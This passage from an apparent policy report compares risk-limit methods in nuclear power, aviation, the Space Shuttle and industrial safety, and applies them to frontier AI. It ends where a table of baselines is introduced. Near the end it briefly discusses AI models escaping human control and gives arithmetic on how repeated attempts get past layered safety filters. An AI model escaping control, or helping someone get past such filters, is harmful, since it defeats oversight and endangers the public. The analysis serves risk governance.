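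### Nuclear goals and the British bands

The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, set its safety goals by comparison with other dangers. An average person living near a plant should face a risk of being promptly killed by a reactor accident that is no more than 0.1% of their risk of dying in all other accidents. If five people in 10,000 die in other accidents each year, the limit is five in 10 million a year. A second goal is that a plant's operation should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of dying of cancer from other causes. The goals were never a regulation, but they influenced how the NRC decides which improvements to require at existing plants.

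Deaths are hard to estimate because they depend on factors such as the weather and the evacuation. The NRC therefore also has an objective for an earlier stage of an accident, that serious damage to a reactor's core should happen less than once in 10,000 years. Core damage does not always hurt people, but engineers can estimate its probability from the reliability of pumps and valves. According to the Federal Railroad Administration, Finland and France set a legal limit on core damage that is ten times stricter.

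Koessler and colleagues report that Britain's nuclear regulator uses two thresholds for the risk of death to a member of the public. It considers a risk above 10^-4 per plant-year (one in 10,000) unacceptable and a risk below 10^-6 (one in a million) broadly acceptable. Between the two, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means reducing it until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The principle comes from a British health and safety law of 1974, and regulators in many countries and industries have since adopted it. The British framework does allow risks above the upper threshold in exceptional circumstances.

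To see how ALARP works, suppose the imaginary developer keeps its 0.5% limit and adds a lower line at 0.05%. Its residual risk of 0.4% falls between the two. Stricter identity checks would halve that risk to 0.2%, preventing at least $2 million of expected damage a year (0.2% of $1 billion). The developer has to introduce the checks if they cost $3 million, which is not grossly more than $2 million, but can refuse if they cost $100 million. With only the 0.5% limit, it could have left the risk at 0.4%.

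If the checks cost $15 million, it would be unclear whether the developer had to run them, because there is no agreed point at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate. Some critics call ALARP vague, and others say that it encourages excessive caution and holds back innovation. The vagueness would be a bigger problem in AI than in nuclear power, because the developer has to estimate how much risk the checks remove before it can compare that reduction with their cost.

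### Reading a curve of frequency against deaths

The British lines limit *individual risk*, the chance that a given person dies. If 10,000 people live near a plant and each has a one-in-a-million chance of dying from it each year, the plant will kill one person a century on average. If a technology exposed all 8 billion people on Earth to the same individual risk, it would kill 8,000 people a year on average. That average could come from about 8,000 deaths every year, or from a one-in-a-million chance each year that everybody dies. All three cases are equally acceptable under a limit on individual risk.

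Regulators therefore often set a separate limit on *societal risk*, the risk of accidents that kill many people at once. They still need the limit on individual risk, because a pipeline that avoids cities but runs past a small village may have a low societal risk but still be very dangerous for the villagers.

The usual way to show societal risk is an F-N curve. The horizontal axis is a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis is F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill *N or more* people. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the value by ten. The limit on acceptable risk is a line that slopes downwards, because deadlier accidents must be rarer to be acceptable.

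Take an invented gas plant with three possible accidents. A fire would kill five people and happens once in 10,000 years. An explosion would kill 50 and happens once in 100,000 years, and a gas cloud would kill 1,000 and happens once in 500,000 years. All three kill at least five people, so the plant's frequency for five or more deaths is the sum of all three. For 50 or more it is the sum of the explosion and the cloud. The American standard for liquefied natural gas plants, NFPA 59A, treats a risk as unacceptable if F is above 10^-3 divided by N:

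| Deaths (N) | Plant's frequency of N or more deaths | Unacceptable above | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.12 × 10^-4 | 2 × 10^-4 | Below the limit |
| 50 | 1.2 × 10^-5 | 2 × 10^-5 | Below the limit |
| 1,000 | 2 × 10^-6 | 1 × 10^-6 | Above the limit |

The plant fails the standard because of the gas cloud, even though the cloud is by far the least likely accident. The operator would have to halve the cloud's likelihood or limit its death toll to 500. Even then, the plant would only be in the ALARP region, because the standard's lower line is a hundred times lower than its upper line, at 10^-5 divided by N.

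The slope of the line depends on how much worse people think it is for many to die at once. Under the NFPA rule, an accident that kills ten times as many people has to be ten times as rare. Risk analysts call this "risk neutral", because the frequency multiplied by the number of deaths stays the same along the line. Some countries use the square of the number of deaths instead, so an accident that kills ten times as many people has to be a hundred times as rare. The reason usually given is that the public reacts more strongly to one crash that kills ten people than to ten crashes that kill one person each.

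Limits for the same number of deaths differ enormously. These are the ones that the Federal Railroad Administration survey's formulas give for accidents with at least 1,000 deaths:

| Rule | Unacceptable above (per year) | Acceptable below (per year) | Applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, transport of dangerous goods | 10^-4 | 10^-7 | Communities near roads, railways and ports, overall |
| NFPA 59A, liquefied natural gas | 10^-6 | 10^-8 | One plant |
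| Belgium | 10^-8 | No lower line | One plant |
| Netherlands | 10^-9 | No lower line | One plant |
| Switzerland, dangerous goods in road tunnels | 10^-9 | 10^-11 | 100 metres of tunnel |

The strictest upper limit is 100,000 times lower than the loosest. Koessler and colleagues, drawing on the same survey, report acceptable levels ranging from 10^-6 to 10^-11. They give the British figure as 10^-6, while the survey's formula gives 10^-7, but with either figure the levels differ by a factor of at least 10,000.

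Some of this disagreement comes from the differences shown in the last column. A country with 100 kilometres of road tunnel has 1,000 of the 100-metre sections to which the Swiss limit applies. Their combined risk could reach 10^-6 a year without any section exceeding the limit. That total is still a hundredth of the British limit, so the countries do disagree about how much risk is acceptable, but by much less than it appears from the limits alone.

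The curves also give little guidance on the largest disasters. The Swiss upper line stops at 10,000 deaths. Hong Kong and the Belgian authorities forbid activities that could kill more than 1,000 people, which amounts to a permitted frequency of zero. No operator can prove a frequency of zero, so many analysts prefer to continue the line downwards. An AI developer worried about pandemics would have to extend the line well beyond the range it was designed for.

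### Inferring a limit from risks people already take

Regulators have derived their limits in three main ways, according to Koessler and colleagues. One is to look at the risks people accept in ordinary life. The best-known version of this approach comes from a 1969 article in *Science* by the American engineer Chauncey Starr. He compared the risks and benefits of various activities and concluded that people will accept about 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities, like skiing, as from those imposed on them.

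The Federal Railroad Administration report cites a yearly risk of death from road travel of 7.7 × 10^-5. Dividing this by 1,000 gives a limit of about 8 × 10^-8 for an involuntary risk with a similar benefit. The risk that criminals misuse an AI model would be involuntary for most of their victims. The NRC's 0.1% goal uses the same factor of a thousand, although it compares the risk from reactors with the risk from all other accidents, not just voluntary ones.

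This approach has advantages. It relies on what people do, and the result is easy to explain to the public ("a thousandth of the risk from driving"). It also gives an acceptable level of risk before the new technology has had any accidents.

However, people may put up with a risk without finding it acceptable. People drive because they have to get to work, and many don't know how dangerous it is. Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues tested Starr's idea in 1978 by asking 76 members of an American civic organisation to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. They generally thought existing risks were too high. This is evidence against the view that existing risks show what society accepts, although a small group from one organisation can't represent society. Starr was partly right, though, because the participants would accept higher risks from more beneficial activities.

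The result also depends on which risks the analyst chooses for comparison. The Railroad Administration's report raises this objection to its own use of the method, because the limits for nuclear plants might be wrong for trains, whose accidents are of a different kind. Road accidents are a particularly poor comparison for AI. They kill a few people at a time, so they don't show what chance of a pandemic people would accept.

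### Copying another industry

Most regulators seem to have taken their risk limits from another industry or country, which is probably why so many use the same individual limit of one in a million a year.

Copying an existing limit saves effort and makes limits more consistent, so that people are not much less protected from one danger than from another. A limit that has been used for decades also has some evidence behind it. For example, the FAA has kept the Concorde values because aircraft designed using them and its other rules have had an acceptable safety record.

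A regulator that copies a risk limit also copies the assumptions behind it, even if they are weak. The aviation limit depends on a rough estimate from the 1960s and a convenient guess of 100 failure conditions. If ten regulators use the same number because nine copied it from the other, it may look as if ten groups of experts agreed on it independently.

The Railroad Administration's survey is a good example of copying risk limits carefully. For trains carrying natural gas, it recommends the numbers in the NFPA standard for gas plants, partly because they are in the middle of the range used elsewhere, but it changes how one of them applies. The NFPA standard permits a higher individual risk in ordinary areas than at schools and hospitals, which take longer to evacuate. After a derailment there may be no time for anyone to evacuate, so the survey proposes the stricter limit, 3 × 10^-7 a year,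 as the threshold for automatic approval everywhere. In ordinary areas, a regulator could still approve a risk of up to 5 × 10^-5 a year if the company showed that it was as low as reasonably practicable.

It's hard to say which industry AI developers should copy. US nuclear regulators compared nuclear power with coal, which they described as its competitor in generating electricity. A general-purpose AI model has no single competitor, because the alternative may be a search engine, a human expert, or nothing, depending on the task.

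### Weighing costs against benefits

The remaining method is to work out how much risk the benefits justify. Koessler and colleagues found that few regulators had done this systematically, the main exception being maritime regulators. They calculated the ratio of deaths to economic benefit in aviation, using airline revenue as the measure of benefit, and applied that ratio to ships. They chose aviation for its good statistics and excellent safety record.

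To illustrate with invented numbers, if aviation causes one death for every $1 billion of revenue, then a ship that earns $10 million a year would be allowed 0.01 expected deaths a year, or one in a century. This method's most important number also comes from another industry. Shipping regulators calculated a ship's benefit but took the amount of risk that each dollar justifies from aviation.

This approach is arguably the most rational. A medicine that saves thousands of lives can justify more risk than a toy, and the other methods account for this only roughly. Koessler and colleagues think AI may need such an approach because its benefits may not be comparable to those of any other industry.

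It also requires the most information. Many of AI's benefits, such as scientific discoveries, may not appear in the developer's revenue. A rule based on revenue would let a company take more risk as its sales grew, whether or not its products had become more useful to anyone else. And a regulator would have to put a value on a human life, which many safety regulators prefer not to do. The Railroad Administration report adds that an approved activity could become unacceptable just because the economy had changed.

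A harder problem is that the people who benefit may not be the people who are harmed. A calculation based on totals can justify a serious danger to a few people if it brings small benefits to many. This is one reason to keep a separate limit on individual risk, regardless of the calculation's result. American rules for oil and gas sites similarly set stricter limits for places such as schools, hospitals and prisons.

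### How scope changes the number

A risk limit is meaningful only if we know which harms it covers. For example, US rules for rocket launches used to set a limit of 30 × 10^-6 expected casualties per launch for each of three dangers: explosive debris, toxic gas and the blast wave. In 2016, regulators simplified licensing by replacing these with a single limit of 100 × 10^-6 for all three combined, only slightly above the old limits' sum of 90 × 10^-6.

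The merger did change which launches could go ahead. A launch with figures of 60 × 10^-6 for debris, 10 × 10^-6 for toxic gas and 5 × 10^-6 for the blast would have failed the old debris limit, but its total of 75 × 10^-6 is within the new combined limit. Merging the limits gives the operator more freedom to reduce whichever danger is cheapest to reduce.

An AI developer could set separate limits for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, or a single limit for their combined risk. A single limit would let it offset a high biological risk with a low cyber risk. That makes sense if the estimates are reliable, but if the developer underestimated the cyber risk, it could accept a biological risk that it ought not to take.

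Limits also depend on the period they cover. Aviation limits are set per flight hour and nuclear limits per reactor-year. Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months might suit AI companies' business cycle, but point out that developing a biological weapon can take several years. If a terrorist group started work with a model's help this year and attacked three years later, a limit on harm within 12 months would not cover the attack.

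A risk limit also depends on the area it covers. In the 1983 version of the US nuclear goals, individual risk covered people within one mile of a plant, and societal risk covered people within 50 miles. A frontier model has users all over the world, and a cyberattack can hit any computer connected to the internet, so an AI limit may need to cover harm anywhere.

Finally, a limit needs a rule for which harms count as caused by the model. At a minimum, it should count only harms that would not have happened without the model, but this still includes a huge number of cases in which the model played a small part. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a limit could cover only direct effects, such as harm to users or harm done by criminals with the model's help. That would exclude job losses caused by AI. Such a rule makes the estimate manageable, but it may also leave out some of the technology's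 largest effects.

### Sharing one limit among many models

Suppose a government decides that society will accept a 10^-4 chance a year (one in 10,000) that AI causes a disaster with at least 1,000 deaths. The number is invented, although it matches the upper British limit for dangerous goods. The government can't simply apply it to each model, because there are many models. If 30 are in use and their risks add up, an equal share for each is:

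10^-4 ÷ 30 ≈ 3.3 × 10^-6 a year

British regulators used the same procedure for Concorde, but they divided the acceptable risk among failure conditions instead of models. If each model's share is also split equally among three types of risk, the limit for each type falls to about 1.1 × 10^-6.

A limit on the total risk from AI has to be divided among the models that contribute to it. Campos and colleagues define a limit for AI as the total risk that society will accept from AI systems. Their example is no more than a 10% chance a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. If 30 models had equal and independent risks, each could have a risk of about 0.35%. But if each developer took 10% as its own limit and each model just met it, the chance of at least one such attack in a year would be 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96%. Even with the imaginary developer's limit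 of 0.5%, 30 models that each just met it would produce a 14% chance a year of a billion-dollar attack.

Dividing the total acceptable risk among models is hard because the number of models isn't fixed. A developer that met its limit in January might exceed it in June because its competitors had released 30 more models. Regulators could reserve part of the total for future models, as the Concorde team in effect did by assuming a generous number of failure conditions, but nobody knows how many models to allow for.

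Equal shares are also hard to defend. A small model that can barely write malware would get the same allowance as the most capable model. The small model would never use most of its share, while the most capable one might have to stay off the market even though the total risk was well within the limit. Giving more useful models larger shares would fix this, but it would require the kind of cost-benefit analysis that few regulators have managed.

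A limit per model would also give developers a larger total allowance for having more models. The Federal Railroad Administration report describes a similar problem with limits per kilometre of track. A railway may impose more total risk on a longer route, so a company could raise its allowance by taking a detour. The report therefore recommends a limit for the whole route. Similarly, a company that split one AI system into five specialised models would get five times the allowance, unless the limit applied to the company as a whole.

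The combined risk of several models may also differ from the sum of their individual risks. If a criminal can already get the same help from 29 models, a thirtieth may make very little difference. Dividing the total acceptable risk by the number of models would then make each model's limit stricter than necessary. The limits could also be too loose, because an attacker could combine several models that are each harmless alone.

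### Proposals for AI

Koessler and colleagues offer no number of their own, but they describe three trade-offs that anyone choosing one has to make.

The most important trade-off in setting a risk limit is between harms and benefits, with larger benefits justifying a higher limit. The next is between reducing risk and limiting the cost of safeguards. A regulator can raise the limit when safeguards are expensive, or keep a firm upper limit and consider cost only below it, as in the ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") approach. The last is between blocking safe models and letting dangerous ones through. A stricter limit makes the first mistake more likely and the second less likely. Because risk estimates are so uncertain, both mistakes are likely to be common, and the limit largely determines which is more common.

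Campos and colleagues, who like Murray's team are mostly at SaferAI, go further towards setting numbers. They want developers to state a "risk tolerance", their term for a risk threshold. In the long term, it should be a probability multiplied by a severity, per unit of time. Until the severity of AI risks is easier to measure, it can be a probability for a scenario described in words, like the 10% for critical infrastructure. They also want developers to justify any large departure from other industries' norms, for example with a detailed cost-benefit analysis.

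The long-term form limits the product of probability and severity, so it treats a 1% chance of 1,000 deaths as equal to a 0.001% chance of a million deaths (ten expected deaths in each case). It has the same risk-neutral slope as the NFPA line and can't reflect the stronger aversion to large disasters that Dutch and Swiss regulators have written into their rules. Most regulators who limit deaths use several pairs of frequency and severity, and an AI limit could do the same.

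The short-term form avoids this problem, but the severity is unclear. "Damage" to critical infrastructure could mean a water company's website going down for an hour or a national blackout in winter. A 10% yearly chance of the website outage might be quite tolerable, but the same chance of a blackout would be far outside anything in the survey of other industries. The 10% figure is only an illustration, but any probability is hard to judge until the harm is defined.

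A group at the University of California, Berkeley, recommended thresholds for eight kinds of risk. Four are common in discussions of frontier AI: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, autonomy and deception. The others are manipulation, toxic content, discrimination and economic disruption. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, summarise the work and recommend safety margins to allow for uncertainty. For example, the imaginary developer might keep its limit at 0.5% but release a model only if the estimate was below 0.25%, so its estimate of 0.4% would be too high. They also want governments, academics and civil society to help set the thresholds, not just companies.

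Newman and colleagues' list has the advantage of including harms that are already common. But they define an intolerable risk threshold as a measurable point at which specific dangerous scenarios become *possible*. That is closer to a capability threshold than to a risk threshold, because it leaves out likelihood. The definition hardly works for discrimination and toxic content, which are already happening, so a useful limit would have to state how much of them is too much.

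The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) reports that developers have no standard numerical definition of a catastrophe, but that their safety frameworks concentrate on severe harm to many people or economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars. For comparison, it cites the British government's register of national risks, which classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or costs tens of billions of pounds. The imaginary developer's billion-dollar attack would be too small to count as a catastrophe by either standard.

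These figures specify how severe a harm must be for a safety framework to cover it, but not how unlikely it must be before a company may release a model. Campos and colleagues wrote in February 2025 that no AI developer had explicitly stated a limit that included both severity and probability. A developer setting a probability limit for 1,000 deaths could find a precedent for almost any choice, from the British limit of 10^-4 a year to the Dutch limit of 10^-9.

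## Why limits are hard to set for a new technology

Most of the industries that set those limits already had decades of experience. AI developers are more like the people who built the first large nuclear plants or the Space Shuttle, who also had to estimate the risk of disasters that hadn't happened yet. We now know a fair amount about how good those estimates were.

### The Reactor Safety Study

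By March 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to estimate the probability and consequences of a major reactor accident, as Wellock recounts in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (2021). Sixty people worked on the project, which took three years and cost about $4 million. The result was the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), better known by its report number, WASH-1400. (The NRC had taken over the AEC's regulatory work that January.)

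American reactors of the types in the study had operated for a combined 200 years or so without a fuel meltdown, the only way a reactor can release a very large amount of radioactivity. That record is limited evidence that meltdowns are rare, because even if each reactor had a one-in-67 chance of melting down every year, there would still be a 5% chance of getting through 200 reactor-years without one.

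Rasmussen's team therefore used event trees and fault trees to trace thousands of ways an accident could unfold, and estimated how likely each was from data on pumps, valves and human error. They then used a computer to work through 140,000 combinations of radioactive release, weather and nearby population.

The Reactor Safety Study estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. With the 100 reactors expected by 1980, that meant a one-in-200 chance of a meltdown somewhere in the United States each year. The most likely meltdown would kill nobody. The chance of an accident that killed 1,000 people or more was one in a million a year for all 100 reactors, about the same as the chance of a meteorite killing that many Americans. According to the study, its probabilities might be too high or too low by a factor of five.

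The team left it to "a broader segment of society" to judge whether this was acceptable. The NRC was less restrained. In its press release announcing the results, it called the study "soundly based and impressive" and repeated the claim that a person living near a plant had only a one-in-five-billion chance a year of dying in an accident there.

### The Lewis review

Some members of Congress distrusted the study, especially its summary, and in 1977 the NRC appointed seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) thought the method was sound and a big improvement on the previous official study, from 1957. That study had estimated how bad an accident could be but not how likely, because nobody then thought the likelihood could be estimated. But Lewis's group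 found serious faults in how Rasmussen's team had applied the method.

They could not tell whether one in 20,000 was too high or too low. The team had given operators no credit for improvising in an emergency, which raised the estimate. It had also dealt badly with common-cause failures, in which one event, such as a fire or an earthquake, disables several safety systems at once. That may have lowered the estimate.

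Suppose a reactor has two emergency pumps and each fails one time in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both pumps will fail together one time in a million. If whatever stops one pump always stops the other, both will fail together one time in 1,000. The true rate could be anywhere between these extremes, depending on details like whether the pumps share a power cable. In some cases Rasmussen's team took the geometric mean of the two extremes (about one in 32,000 here), which Lewis and colleagues called arbitrary.

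The team had also studied only two reactors in detail and applied the results to 98 others. One of the two had an automatic pump shutdown that made a meltdown ten times less likely in one type of accident, but many of the others didn't have it.

For these and other reasons, Lewis and colleagues were sure the true uncertainty was larger than a factor of five, though they couldn't say how much larger. They also complained that outsiders could hardly follow the calculations, let alone check them, and that the summary, the part most politicians read, understated the uncertainty.

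The NRC accepted these findings in January 1979. Its chairman told Congress that the commission had withdrawn its endorsement of the summary and did not regard the estimate of overall risk as reliable (Hendrie, 1979). Its staff could still use the numbers to compare designs, but not as the main basis for any regulatory decision.

### Three Mile Island and the safety goals

Ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the reactor's core melted. The containment building kept in most of the radioactivity.

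The accident suggests that the estimate of one in 20,000 a year was too low, but a single event can't show by how much. Lewis and colleagues had counted about 300 years of operation for the largest commercial reactors. The chance of a meltdown in that time would have been 1.5% at one in 20,000 a year, and about 7% at one in 4,000, the top of the range that Rasmussen's team had given.

The team had done better at identifying the main sources of risk. It found that small coolant leaks and operator errors were major contributors, and both played a part in the Three Mile Island accident, as Thomas Wellock points out in *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history published by the NRC. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not reflect this finding. The NRC might have prevented the accident by acting on the finding sooner,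 even with a poor estimate of total risk.

Official inquiries into the accident called for more use of risk assessment, and the NRC began work on numerical safety goals. It had a draft by July 1982, published goals for a trial period in 1983 and adopted them in August 1986. By then American companies had been running nuclear power plants for almost 30 years.

### The Space Shuttle

Estimates of the space shuttle's risk varied even more. In January 1986 the shuttle Challenger broke up soon after launch, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated, reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about one in 100 per flight to one in 100,000. Working engineers gave the high figures, and managers gave the very low ones. At one in 100,000, he noted,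 NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

NASA flew 135 shuttle missions between 1981 and 2011 and lost two shuttles, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. The chance of losing at least two was 39% if the engineers' figure of one loss in 100 flights was right, and about one in a million if the managers' figure was right.

Near the end of the shuttle programme, NASA analysts used what they had learned to re-estimate the risk of past flights. They put it at roughly one in 10 for the early flights and one in 90 for the last ones, so even the engineers seem to have been optimistic about the early flights. At a risk of one in 10 per flight, NASA had only an 8% chance of completing the 24 flights it flew before losing Challenger. The risk fell mostly after the two disasters, when NASA had to fix the faults that caused them, rather than steadily with practice.

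### Too few accidents to learn from

Both records show how hard it is to estimate the risk of something that has rarely or never happened. Even the shuttle's whole history gives only a rough estimate. If the risk had been the same on every flight, two losses in 135 flights would be compatible (at the usual 95% confidence level) with a risk per flight of anywhere from about one in 550 to one in 19.

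In his 1972 essay *Science and Trans-Science*, Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, called this kind of problem "trans-scientific", meaning a question that people can ask of science but can't use science to answer. One of his examples was the effect of very low doses of radiation. Testing directly whether 150 millirems raised the mutation rate in mice by half a percent would take about 8 billion mice. Another example was the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident, which would take perhaps 1,000 reactors running for 10,000 years to measure.

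Weinberg thought experts could still help with such questions, and he wanted them to make clear where the science stopped. He thought the public should take part in the decisions beyond that point. Setting a limit for a new technology is trans-scientific both because nobody can measure the risk and because even a perfect measurement would not show how much risk to accept.

Lewis and colleagues were more hopeful about expert judgement. They pointed out that final racecourse odds are only the opinions of handicappers and bettors, yet match the results remarkably well over the long run. But handicappers and bettors see the results of thousands of races. Nobody who estimated reactor risk in 1975 had seen a commercial reactor of this type melt down, and nobody has yet seen an epidemic caused with the help of AI.

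### Missing failures and interested estimators

The nuclear record also shows how easily analysts can overlook a type of failure. In March 1975, when Rasmussen's team had nearly finished its study, a worker looking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to cable insulation. The fire disabled many of the plant's safety systems. The team added an analysis of the fire to its final report and concluded that fires contributed very little to the total risk. Lewis and colleagues were unconvinced and had similar doubts about earthquakes.

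The reviewers disagreed about what else the study might have missed. In the three years since it came out, nobody had found a new type of accident that would double its risk estimate, and some reviewers thought unknown accidents could multiply the risk by a small factor at most. Frank von Hippel, a physicist at Princeton, doubted that anyone could be so confident about such a complicated machine.

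The shuttle is a poorer example of this problem, because NASA knew about the faults that caused both disasters. Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets on flights before Challenger's last, and foam from the fuel tank had hit other shuttles before a piece of it broke Columbia's wing. Managers concluded from the safe return of those flights that the damage was tolerable. Feynman compared this reasoning to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot "is little comfort for the next" (quoted in Motherboard's *The Challenger Disaster's Minority Report*).

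The shuttle record does illustrate the danger of relying on people who want the answer to be low. Engineers and managers at the same agency gave estimates that differed by a factor of 1,000. Feynman thought that management had exaggerated the shuttle's reliability to persuade either outsiders or itself. The nuclear estimates had a similar problem. The AEC both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and according to the NRC's history, some of its officials wanted the study to prove that reactors were safe. An NRC document shows that government regulatory staff who reviewed a draft in 1974 thought its accident probabilities were too high. Four years later, Lewis and colleagues could not tell whether the estimates were too high or too low.

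### Limits set before the benefits are clear

How much risk is worth taking depends on the benefits, and early forecasts of benefits can be as poor as forecasts of accidents. In the early 1970s NASA expected to fly the space shuttle dozens of times a year, which would have made spaceflight cheap and routine, but it averaged four or five flights a year. Nuclear planners were also too optimistic. Rasmussen's team discussed what would happen if the United States had 1,000 reactors in 2000, but it had only about 100. A government that had set risk limits in 1972 to match the expected benefits could have accepted far too much risk.

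Waiting until a new technology's benefits are clearer before setting limits can make the technology harder to control. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem, now known as Collingridge's dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society can easily change its course but doesn't know enough about the harm to justify doing so. By the time the harm is obvious, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. He gave the example of a British royal commission in the early days of the car, which thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they threw up from the roads.

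Collingridge advised decision-makers to prefer options whose mistakes they could discover early and correct cheaply, because he did not expect better forecasting to solve the dilemma. Nuclear power does badly by this standard, because a plant takes years to build and then runs for decades. If the NRC had decided in 1986 that its goals should be a hundred times stricter, it might have had to make owners rebuild or close most of the country's reactors.

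His argument favours setting a rough limit early and revising it often, because a carefully researched limit is little use if enforcing it has become impractical by the time it arrives. But even a rough limit creates expectations that make it harder to revise. A company that has spent a billion dollars on a model because the model met this year's limit will resist a stricter one next year.

### Where AI is harder

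AI shares all of these difficulties. Severe accidents are absent or rare, analysts may miss important ways things could go wrong, developers usually estimate the risk of their own products, and nobody knows how large the benefits will be. In several respects, limits are also harder to set for AI than for reactors or shuttles.

One reason limits are hard to set is that AI changes quickly. The reactor safety study WASH-1400 took three years, but the reactors it covered were still running decades later, so the work remained relevant. If an equally thorough study of an AI model took three years, the developer would probably have replaced the model several times before the study was finished. Ziosi and colleagues partly blame this pace for the lack of a stable scientific consensus about frontier AI.

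Rasmussen's team warned against multiplying its estimate by 1,000 to predict the risk from 1,000 reactors in 2000, because cars and aircraft had become safer with experience and reactors probably would too. An AI developer can't assume that its models will become safer over time, because the next one may have better safeguards but will probably also be more capable of doing harm.

Harms from AI also don't share a common step, as the worst reactor accidents do. Rasmussen's team could not prove that it had thought of every accident, but it had a good argument that it hadn't missed much. A plant contains only a few large sources of radioactivity, a very large release requires the fuel to melt however the accident begins, and physicists understand what makes fuel melt. A general-purpose AI model can cause harm in many ways that have little in common. Ziosi and colleagues note that what a frontier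 model can do depends on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it, and that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

Adversaries also make limits hard to set. Rasmussen's team left sabotage out of its calculations and covered only accidental failures by equipment and people. Unlike failing equipment, criminals look for weak points and share what they find. If a developer has three independent filters that each miss one harmful request in ten, a single request has a one-in-1,000 chance of getting past all three. A criminal who automates 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, even if he learns nothing from his failures. In practice he will learn from them, so last year's data on how well the filters worked may be a poor guide to this year.

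The most difficult case is loss of human control over an AI system. Analysts in 1975 had no past frequency for meltdowns either, but 200 reactor-years of safe operation were at least evidence about reactors of the same kind. The fact that today's models have not escaped human control is very weak evidence about future models, which may be able to do things that today's cannot. Analysts also cannot build an estimate from the failure rates of parts, as Rasmussen's team did with pumps and valves, because there are no such rates for the steps by which a model might escape control. Estimates of this risk therefore rest almost entirely on judgement, and Lewis's racecourse comparison gives little reason to trust that judgement when there are no past cases to learn from.

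Limits are easier to set for AI than for nuclear power in some ways. A developer can run a model through thousands of simulated emergencies in a day, but nobody can test reactors by causing thousands of meltdowns. Small failures also surface quickly when millions of people use a product. And a company that hasn't published a model's weights can withdraw it within hours, so by Collingridge's standard such a model is a much better technology than nuclear power. This advantage shrinks as hospitals, banks and governments come to rely on the model.

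### Decisions accept risk anyway

The usual argument for setting a numerical limit despite these difficulties is that a company accepts some risk whenever it releases a model, with or without a written limit. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a system that raises the chance that somebody acquires a biological weapon by 0.01%.

A company's decisions sometimes reveal an unwritten limit. Suppose the imaginary developer had never adopted its 0.5% limit, but had released a model with an estimated risk of 0.4% and held back one at 1%. Its real limit would be between those two figures. If it then released a model at 2% because a competitor was about to launch, it would have at least doubled the risk it was willing to take. Probably nobody would notice, whereas with a written limit someone would have to explain the change.

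This reply shows that the alternative to a written limit is an unwritten one, but not that anyone can tell whether a model meets the written one. A highly uncertain estimate can also do harm. Lewis and colleagues found that people had used WASH-1400 to argue that reactor risks were acceptable without realising how uncertain its figures were. Readers of an AI company's announcement could easily make the same mistake with a figure like 0.4%.

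The better argument for starting early is that nuclear estimates became useful through revision. Some benefits came quickly. In one of the two reactors that Rasmussen's team studied, a valve problem was the largest contributor to the meltdown risk, and by 1978 plants with the same problem had dealt with it. The NRC later updated the whole study in a report known as NUREG-1150, and in June 1989 it set up a committee of American and foreign experts to review the report. The NRC acknowledged that nobody could calculate the frequency of core damage with certainty, so the new study gave it as a probability distribution. The study also covered differences between plants. These changes addressed some of the main criticisms in the Lewis review.

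Today the NRC combines such estimates with engineering judgement. AI developers could start by using estimates to compare options, a modest use that the NRC allowed in 1979. The imaginary developer may have no idea whether its residual risk is really 0.4%, but it could still have good reason to believe that identity checks reduce the risk more than account monitoring does. Even that comparison could turn out to be wrong, since criminals may find a way round the identity checks first.

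Touzet and colleagues want developers to keep revising their risk models as new test results and incidents come in. The nuclear industry had time to do this because reactors changed little in the fourteen years between WASH-1400 and the 1989 review of its successor. Regulators also learned a great deal from the accident at Three Mile Island, which destroyed a reactor but killed nobody at the time. AI developers can't count on their first serious accident being so mild.

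## Total risk and added risk

Suppose the chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack from any source is 2% a year before the imaginary developer releases its model, and the release raises it to 2.1%. The total risk is 2.1%, and the added risk, or marginal risk, is 0.1 percentage points. If a government requires the total risk to stay below 1%, the developer can't release the model. It couldn't release a harmless model either, because the total risk was already over the limit. But a rule that no release may add more than 0.15 percentage points would allow the release.

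In a safer world, the results could be reversed. If the model raised the chance of an attack from 0.1% to 0.4%, the total would be well under 1%, but the added 0.3 points would be twice what the second rule allows.

The developer's own estimate of 0.4% is the chance that criminals use this model in a billion-dollar attack, including attacks they would have managed with other tools. The added risk could therefore be much lower than 0.4 percentage points, depending on what those other tools are.

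### The choice of baseline

Developers and researchers measure added risk against several baselines. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), lists human performance on the same task, the world at some earlier date, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. Another common baseline is what is already publicly available. Amazon's 2025 framework includes public research and tools such as internet search in this baseline, and Microsoft's also includes open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

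The table applies four baselines to the developer's estimate of 0.4% a year.

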